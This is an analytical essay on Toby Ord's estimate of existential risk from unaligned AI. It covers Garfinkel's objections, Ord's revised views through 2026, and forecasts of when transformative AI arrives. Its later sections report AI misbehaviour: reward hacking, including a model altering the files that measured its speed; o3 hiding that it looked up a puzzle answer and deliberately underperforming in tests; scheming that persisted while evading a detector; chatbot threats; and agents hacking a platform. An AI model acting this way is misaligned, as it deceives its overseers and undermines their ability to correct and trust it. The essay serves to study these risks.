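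Two people who agree about when AGI will arrive can therefore still disagree widely about the danger. The 2016 survey poses a problem for Ord because its median estimate of the risk if AGI is developed was 5 per cent, and his comparable figure of 20 per cent is four times higher. Using the researchers' figure lowers the risk from AI to 2.5 per cent and Ord's total for all existential risks from about one in six to about one in nine.

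### The largest estimate is also the least certain

Ord accepts that his estimate could be far off. He calls AI "the most speculative case for a major risk in this book". When Wiblin and colleagues asked about someone who thought the chance of surviving AGI was 95 per cent, he said the claim was strong but not unreasonable. He said an overall risk of 2 per cent would not be very different from his own 10 per cent, because it doesn't take much evidence to move such an uncertain number by a factor of five. He also thought people should do much the same things at either level of risk.

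Ord's estimate for unaligned AI is both his largest and his least certain. He explains that the 10 per cent is an average over many possibilities. If the true risk were equally likely to be 1 per cent or 19 per cent, the average would be 10 per cent, and good evidence could quickly move it a long way in either direction. By contrast, a long record of survival has already ruled out high values for the natural risks.

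If AI researchers think there is an even chance of building something smarter than people, Ord sees no reason to begin by assuming people will stay in control. Some scientists would start from a tiny probability of catastrophe and make him prove it should be higher. He thinks this is a useful rule for deciding what to publish but a poor way to form beliefs.

Arden Koehler, one of his interviewers, objected that this could justify worrying most about whatever we know least about. Ord agreed that uncertainty alone is not enough. He said he would be far less concerned without the comparison with human intelligence and the arguments about why a system might deceive people. So a critic who undermined those arguments would have good grounds for lowering Ord's estimate.

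### Garfinkel's criticism

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Ord's institute, tried to do roughly this in Lempel, Wiblin and Harris's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (2020). The interview came out four months after *The Precipice*, but he was not responding to Ord, since he had recorded it about a year before its release, as he explained in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*. He mainly criticised an older version of the argument, especially as presented in *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

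Garfinkel objected that the classic arguments assume a sudden jump in ability, in which a single AI system goes from unimpressive to far beyond human level while the rest of the world stays much the same. If progress is gradual, people will see smaller failures first and can learn from them. There will also be many other systems of similar ability, some of which could help catch one that misbehaves.

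This mainly affects the part of Ord's argument where one system escapes and outmatches everybody. It doesn't affect his claims that intelligence gave humans their power or that AGI is likely this century. Defenders reply that a jump would make things worse but isn't necessary for catastrophe. Ord's slow slide doesn't involve one. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) breaks the argument into explicit premises about what will happen by 2070, uses Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, and doesn't depend on one system leaping ahead. Carlsmith first put the risk at about 5 per cent, then raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent in May 2022.

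That seems like a good answer to the claim that the argument fails without a jump. But gradual progress should still make catastrophe less likely, because it gives people time to correct their mistakes. How much less likely depends on whether competing companies and countries would stop to correct them.

Garfinkel's other objection is that the classic arguments treat a system's goals as separate from the training that makes it capable. Their premises are that a very intelligent system could in principle have almost any goal, and that most possible goals would be bad for people. But developers don't pick goals at random. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded only for collecting dust might rip up the carpet to find more. Its makers would notice this long before the robot could threaten anyone, and they couldn't sell it until they had fixed the problem. On this view, making a system useful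 already involves giving it roughly the right goals.

Ord claims that nobody can specify human values and that a capable system would therefore resist its makers. But a flawed copy of human values might be good enough if developers keep correcting it as the system improves.

Defenders answer that training only corrects behaviour that people can see. A system that shares its makers' goals and one that pretends to would get the same rewards, and Ord expects a sufficiently intelligent system to pretend. Garfinkel's point still partly answers this, because a system would have to develop bad goals and learn to hide them before anyone caught it. Ord's 20 per cent is probably too high if developers can reliably detect early, clumsy attempts at deception, but it could easily be too low if systems learn to hide their goals before developers learn to find them.

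In a later interview, Hear This Idea's *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance*, Garfinkel still included AI systems getting out of control among the main risks. He doubted that anyone could have done much to change the long-term effects of the agricultural or industrial revolutions, but he thought AI safety was the area where people today were most likely to be able to make a permanent difference.

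## Have events since 2020 borne out Ord's case about AI?

Ord finished writing *The Precipice* in 2019, when the leading AI systems played games. DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the best human Go players, and other systems were taking on professionals at the video games StarCraft and Dota. These systems learned through reinforcement learning, often by playing huge numbers of games against copies of themselves. Ord had systems like these in mind when he described a machine that evades its makers' control.

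They were also very narrow. AlphaZero could play chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but not a card game, where some information is hidden. They also had no way to learn what people care about. In a May 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord said that even when a game involves shooting at figures on a screen, it isn't clear that the program has any concept of killing. It might treat a death like the capture of a knight in chess.

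Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, begin with a different kind of training, called pre-training. The model is given part of a text and guesses the next word, and the training process adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the right word more likely. Ord said on the podcast Within Reason, according to the transcript in Metacast's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), that this works much faster than learning from games because a whole game of Go yields one piece of information, whether the strategy won, while every word of a text yields a new lesson.

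Pre-training teaches a model to write like a person, though, and Ord argued in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk he gave in February 2024, that abilities learned this way may level off around the human range. That range is special for a system that learns from human writing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about AI, had expected progress to pass straight through it because he saw nothing special about it.

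### What Ord changed his mind about

In the talk, Ord revisited four of the biggest risks in the book. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, because emissions were well below the worst projections and scientists had narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide to between 2.5 and 4°C. The nuclear risk had risen, in his view, because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the approaching end of the last major US–Russian arms treaty and the loss of the largest funder of work to reduce it. The evidence on pandemics was mixed. Covid-19 had shown how weak the responsible institutions were, but scientists had produced several vaccines within a year, when the previous record was ten years.

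Developments in AI were mixed too. A language model that has only been pre-trained imitates text and isn't trying to achieve anything, so Ord accepted that the scenario he had focused on in the book "doesn't directly apply". He called this "a big deal". He said people could probably turn language models into agents but didn't have to. A laboratory might build a very capable system that only answered questions and use it to help make later agents safe.

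Ord was much less happy about the race between companies. In 2023 Microsoft put an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 into its Bing search engine to challenge Google. The chatbot threatened revenge on a journalist who had written a negative story about it, and threatened to kill a researcher in AI ethics. Ord thought it was only playing a character who wanted revenge, but he was worried that one of the largest companies in the world had released it anyway, and that Google had responded by merging its two AI laboratories and hurrying its own models into products.

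Governments, however, had moved faster than he expected. Within 16 months the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China, 28 countries and the European Union had signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and the US and UK had each set up an AI safety institute.

Ord gave no new probabilities in the talk. He said his original figures were rounded and none had moved very far. In the May 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours asked whether his one-in-ten estimate for AI had gone up or down, and he said he wasn't sure. Neither the good nor the bad news of those five years had much visible effect on his most important estimate.

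### Why he expected no catastrophe for a while

In early 2025 Ord gave his clearest account of what had gone better than he feared, in a conversation with James Pethokoukis, host of Faster, Please! (transcript in ivy.fm's *Podcasts about Toby Ord*). He said that language models have read more moral philosophy than he has, and almost every novel ever published, in which people constantly judge each other's behaviour. The models are good at recognizing when an action is inappropriate, he said. In 2020 he had thought it would be extremely hard to get that knowledge into a machine. He said the remaining problem was to get models to care about it.

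He also pointed out that the models weren't built as agents, and that the newer ones reason in plain English before they answer. A person or another program can check that written reasoning for signs of trouble, whereas hardly anyone can interpret the numbers inside a neural network.

Ord told Pethokoukis that he did not expect an existential catastrophe from AI in the next couple of years. One reason was that the best models needed so much computing power that only a few specialized sites in the world could run them. A model therefore could not escape by copying itself onto ordinary computers, and people could still turn it off.

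His other reason was that models couldn't carry out long plans, and he gave booking a flight as an example. If a model has a 90 per cent chance of completing each step of a ten-step task, its chance of completing them all is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. This assumes that the model can't notice a mistake and recover from it, which was roughly true at the time. But this protection could disappear quickly as models improve. At 99 per cent per step, a model completes the ten-step task about 90 per cent of the time, and completes a hundred-step task about as often as it used to complete the ten-step one.

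Even so, Ord told Pethokoukis that one in six was "still about right" for the total existential risk this century, and that most of it came from AI.

### Reinforcement learning comes back

By May 2025, some of the hopeful changes had reversed. Ord told 80,000 Hours that the changes had been at their peak when he gave his 2024 talk. Companies had found that making models bigger was bringing smaller gains, partly because they were running out of good text. So they let models spend longer on each question and brought back reinforcement learning. In this training, a model attempts a mathematics or programming problem many times, a program checks the answers, and whatever produced the right ones is made more likely.

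This works very well for problems with answers that a program can check. But it also rewards systems for passing the check without doing what the developers wanted, which is called reward hacking. Ord knew of this from game-playing systems. One learned to hop back and forth across the edge of the screen in an Atari game, which loaded a new map each time, until a prize appeared nearby. It scored more that way than by playing properly.

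Ord found a newer example in OpenAI's publicity. The company had published its o3 model's working on a brain-teaser to show how well the model could reason about pictures. The puzzle showed the numbers 1, 3, 5, 2, 4 and a question mark. The numbers are the positions on a gear stick, so the answer is R, for reverse. Ord looked for where the model got the idea and found that, just before, it had searched the web for the puzzle and reached a newspaper page that gave the solution. The working then continued as if the model had thought of cars by itself.

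In another example, a company announced that it had used the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to speed up some important machine-learning code, in one case making it about 100 times faster. The results were spurious. As Ord recalled it, the system had in some cases altered the files that measured the speed.

These examples are more telling than most laboratory tests of AI deception because nobody was trying to provoke the behavior. The people involved wanted useful work from the models and ended up embarrassing themselves in public.

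By November 2025 Ord was saying that models had become "more like agents again", according to Metacast. He compared them to a clever pupil who cares only about marks and tries to work out what the examiner wants to hear. He also described tests by Apollo Research, which worked with OpenAI to read o3's reasoning, normally hidden from users. The model often reasoned that it was probably being tested. In some tests the researchers told it that scoring too high would stop its release, and it deliberately did badly.

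Researchers call this scheming, meaning that a system deceives its user to pursue a different goal from the user's. Ord said that OpenAI had also tried to train scheming out of a model with the help of a detector. By the end the detector found nothing, but the model was still scheming and had learned to avoid detection.

Garfinkel objected that developers would notice early, clumsy deception and correct it. In this experiment they did notice it, but their correction hid the problem, as one would expect from Ord's argument. This doesn't mean every correction will fail, and OpenAI learned from the failure. It said it would not train models to make their reasoning look better, so that the reasoning would stay honest.

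When the host of Within Reason asked Ord if AI was still the most speculative major risk, as the book had put it, Ord said it was certainly less speculative now. But he also said that some bright people in the field thought the danger overblown, and that aligning these systems might turn out not to be so hard. In the book he had found a takeover by AI the most plausible danger. Now he listed three others alongside it: a seizure of power by a politician or company head with AI's help, a biological weapon made with AI's advice, and a slow loss of control as AI systems earned a growing share of the world's money. He no longer knew which posed the most risk and warned that some remedies for one would make another worse.

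### How his reasons look at the end of 2026

No existential catastrophe has occurred in the nearly two years since Ord's conversation with Pethokoukis, so his short-term forecast has held, though his reasons for it have held up less well.

AI has improved fastest at carrying out long plans. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though they are still much weaker at untidy work. In July 2026 Wiblin (2026) reviewed experiments in which AI managers ran a real café and a shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork, and concluded that models still struggled with complex real-world tasks. Ord's point that AI can't carry out long plans therefore still holds for running a business, but no longer for writing software or breaking into computers, which are the skills an escaping system would need first.

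After Wiblin recorded that review, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The break-in shows a limit to the argument from computing power. A model can do damage without copying itself, because it can act on other people's computers while running in its owner's data centre. The owner's ability to switch it off is still an important safeguard, but it depends on somebody noticing what the model is doing.

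Ord had made a related argument about cost in 2025. If companies get better performance by letting a model think longer, they pay for the extra computing every time they use it. He gave the example of a system that costs $10,000 an hour when it might have cost a dollar. Wiblin inferred that the world might not have enough computing power to run as many copies of the first superhuman systems as a rebellion would need. Ord agreed that high prices would slow things down at first, but said that computing has always become cheaper.

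One reason for long-term hope was that models contain a great deal of knowledge about human values. They still do, but the models that gamed their tests had been trained on the same novels and moral philosophy as the rest, and knowledge was only half of what Ord wanted. Another reason was that the systems weren't agents, but that advantage has largely gone because companies chose to build agents.

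Ord now seems to value readable reasoning more than anything else on his list. In an interview recorded in July 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, he called it "an absolute gift" and said that nobody had planned it as a safety measure. It could easily be lost, because a new design might let a model do more of its thinking without writing anything down, and a company might adopt that design merely to halve its computing costs. Ord said that inventing such a method might be the worst piece of research in history if it gave a real advantage and came into use. He wants companies to agree now not to try to develop one.

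### How soon

Ord's numbers in that interview were about timing. He put the chance of "transformative AI" within five years at about 20 per cent, and his even-odds date was 2038. By transformative he means that AI systems could take over the world if they wanted to, and that science and technology are advancing at least twice as fast as before. He thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it will take less than about three years and a 10 per cent chance that it will take more than about a hundred. He had already argued in *Broad Timelines*, an essay from March 2026, that nobody has enough evidence to pin the date down and that people should plan for both early and late arrival.

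These dates complicate Ord's one in ten estimate. In the book, he gave AI more intelligent than humanity a 50 per cent chance of arriving within a century. His 2026 range implies something like 90 per cent for transformative AI. If he still put the chance of catastrophe given such a system at 20 per cent, the overall risk would be 0.9 × 0.2, or 18 per cent. For the overall risk to stay at 10 per cent, the chance of catastrophe given such a system would have to fall to about 11 per cent. This is only a rough check, because the two definitions of AI don't match exactly. But anyone who keeps the one in ten while bringing the dates forward this much implies that such AI, if it arrives, is about half as dangerous as it looked in 2020. AI's knowledge of human values and its readable reasoning might justify that, though the return of scheming agents makes it harder to defend.

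Others expect much faster progress. In July, by Ord's account, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, gave AI a 10 per cent chance of reaching roughly this level within nine months and even odds within about four years. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave even odds that AI would fully automate AI research within five years. Much of the disagreement is about what happens when AI systems improve AI. If each generation builds a better one, progress could become explosive.

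Ord thinks this is credible but unlikely. He argues that research isn't the same as programming, and that even if programming took no time, somebody would still have to come up with new ideas. In July he saw little evidence that AI systems could do so. He expects the growth in computing power to slow around 2030, because chipmakers can't keep converting factories from phone chips to AI chips once most factories have switched. He also thinks that even an extraordinarily intelligent system would start out like a brilliant new graduate, without the years of experience that senior jobs require. He guesses that this could add a delay of six months to 20 years, depending on the job.

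Wiblin replied that AI research may consist largely of trying many small changes and keeping the ones that help, which existing systems might already do well. He added that companies could pay people to grade a model's work on untidy tasks, which by some estimates would only double the cost of training it. Ord agreed with all of this, and said he couldn't rule out Kokotajlo's nine months. He therefore doubts confident short forecasts but still accepts the danger. In the same conversation he listed several ways even a brief burst of self-improvement would make things worse. Safety work would fall behind, a misaligned system could pass its goals on to its successors, society would skip the weaker versions it might have learned from, and the leading company could pull far ahead of everyone else.

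If progress is gradual instead, he thinks governments will see the threat and that the United States and China could agree not to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at every intellectual task. He would like a moratorium on it rather than a pause, which, in Wiblin's (2026) summary of his view, implies that work restarts automatically. He takes Covid-19 as his model for how people come to recognize a threat. Early in 2020 he cancelled a book tour of America when that still looked eccentric, and two weeks later the need to cancel was obvious to everybody.

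Ord's earlier remarks are less encouraging. In 2024 he said that during the pandemic people united against the virus for a few months and then split along the usual political lines. In 2025 he worried that after enough reports of AI systems misbehaving, the public might stop paying attention to them. The break-in at Hugging Face was the sort of visible and survivable failure that his hopes for a treaty depend on, but negotiating a treaty would take much longer than the few months that unity lasted in the pandemic.
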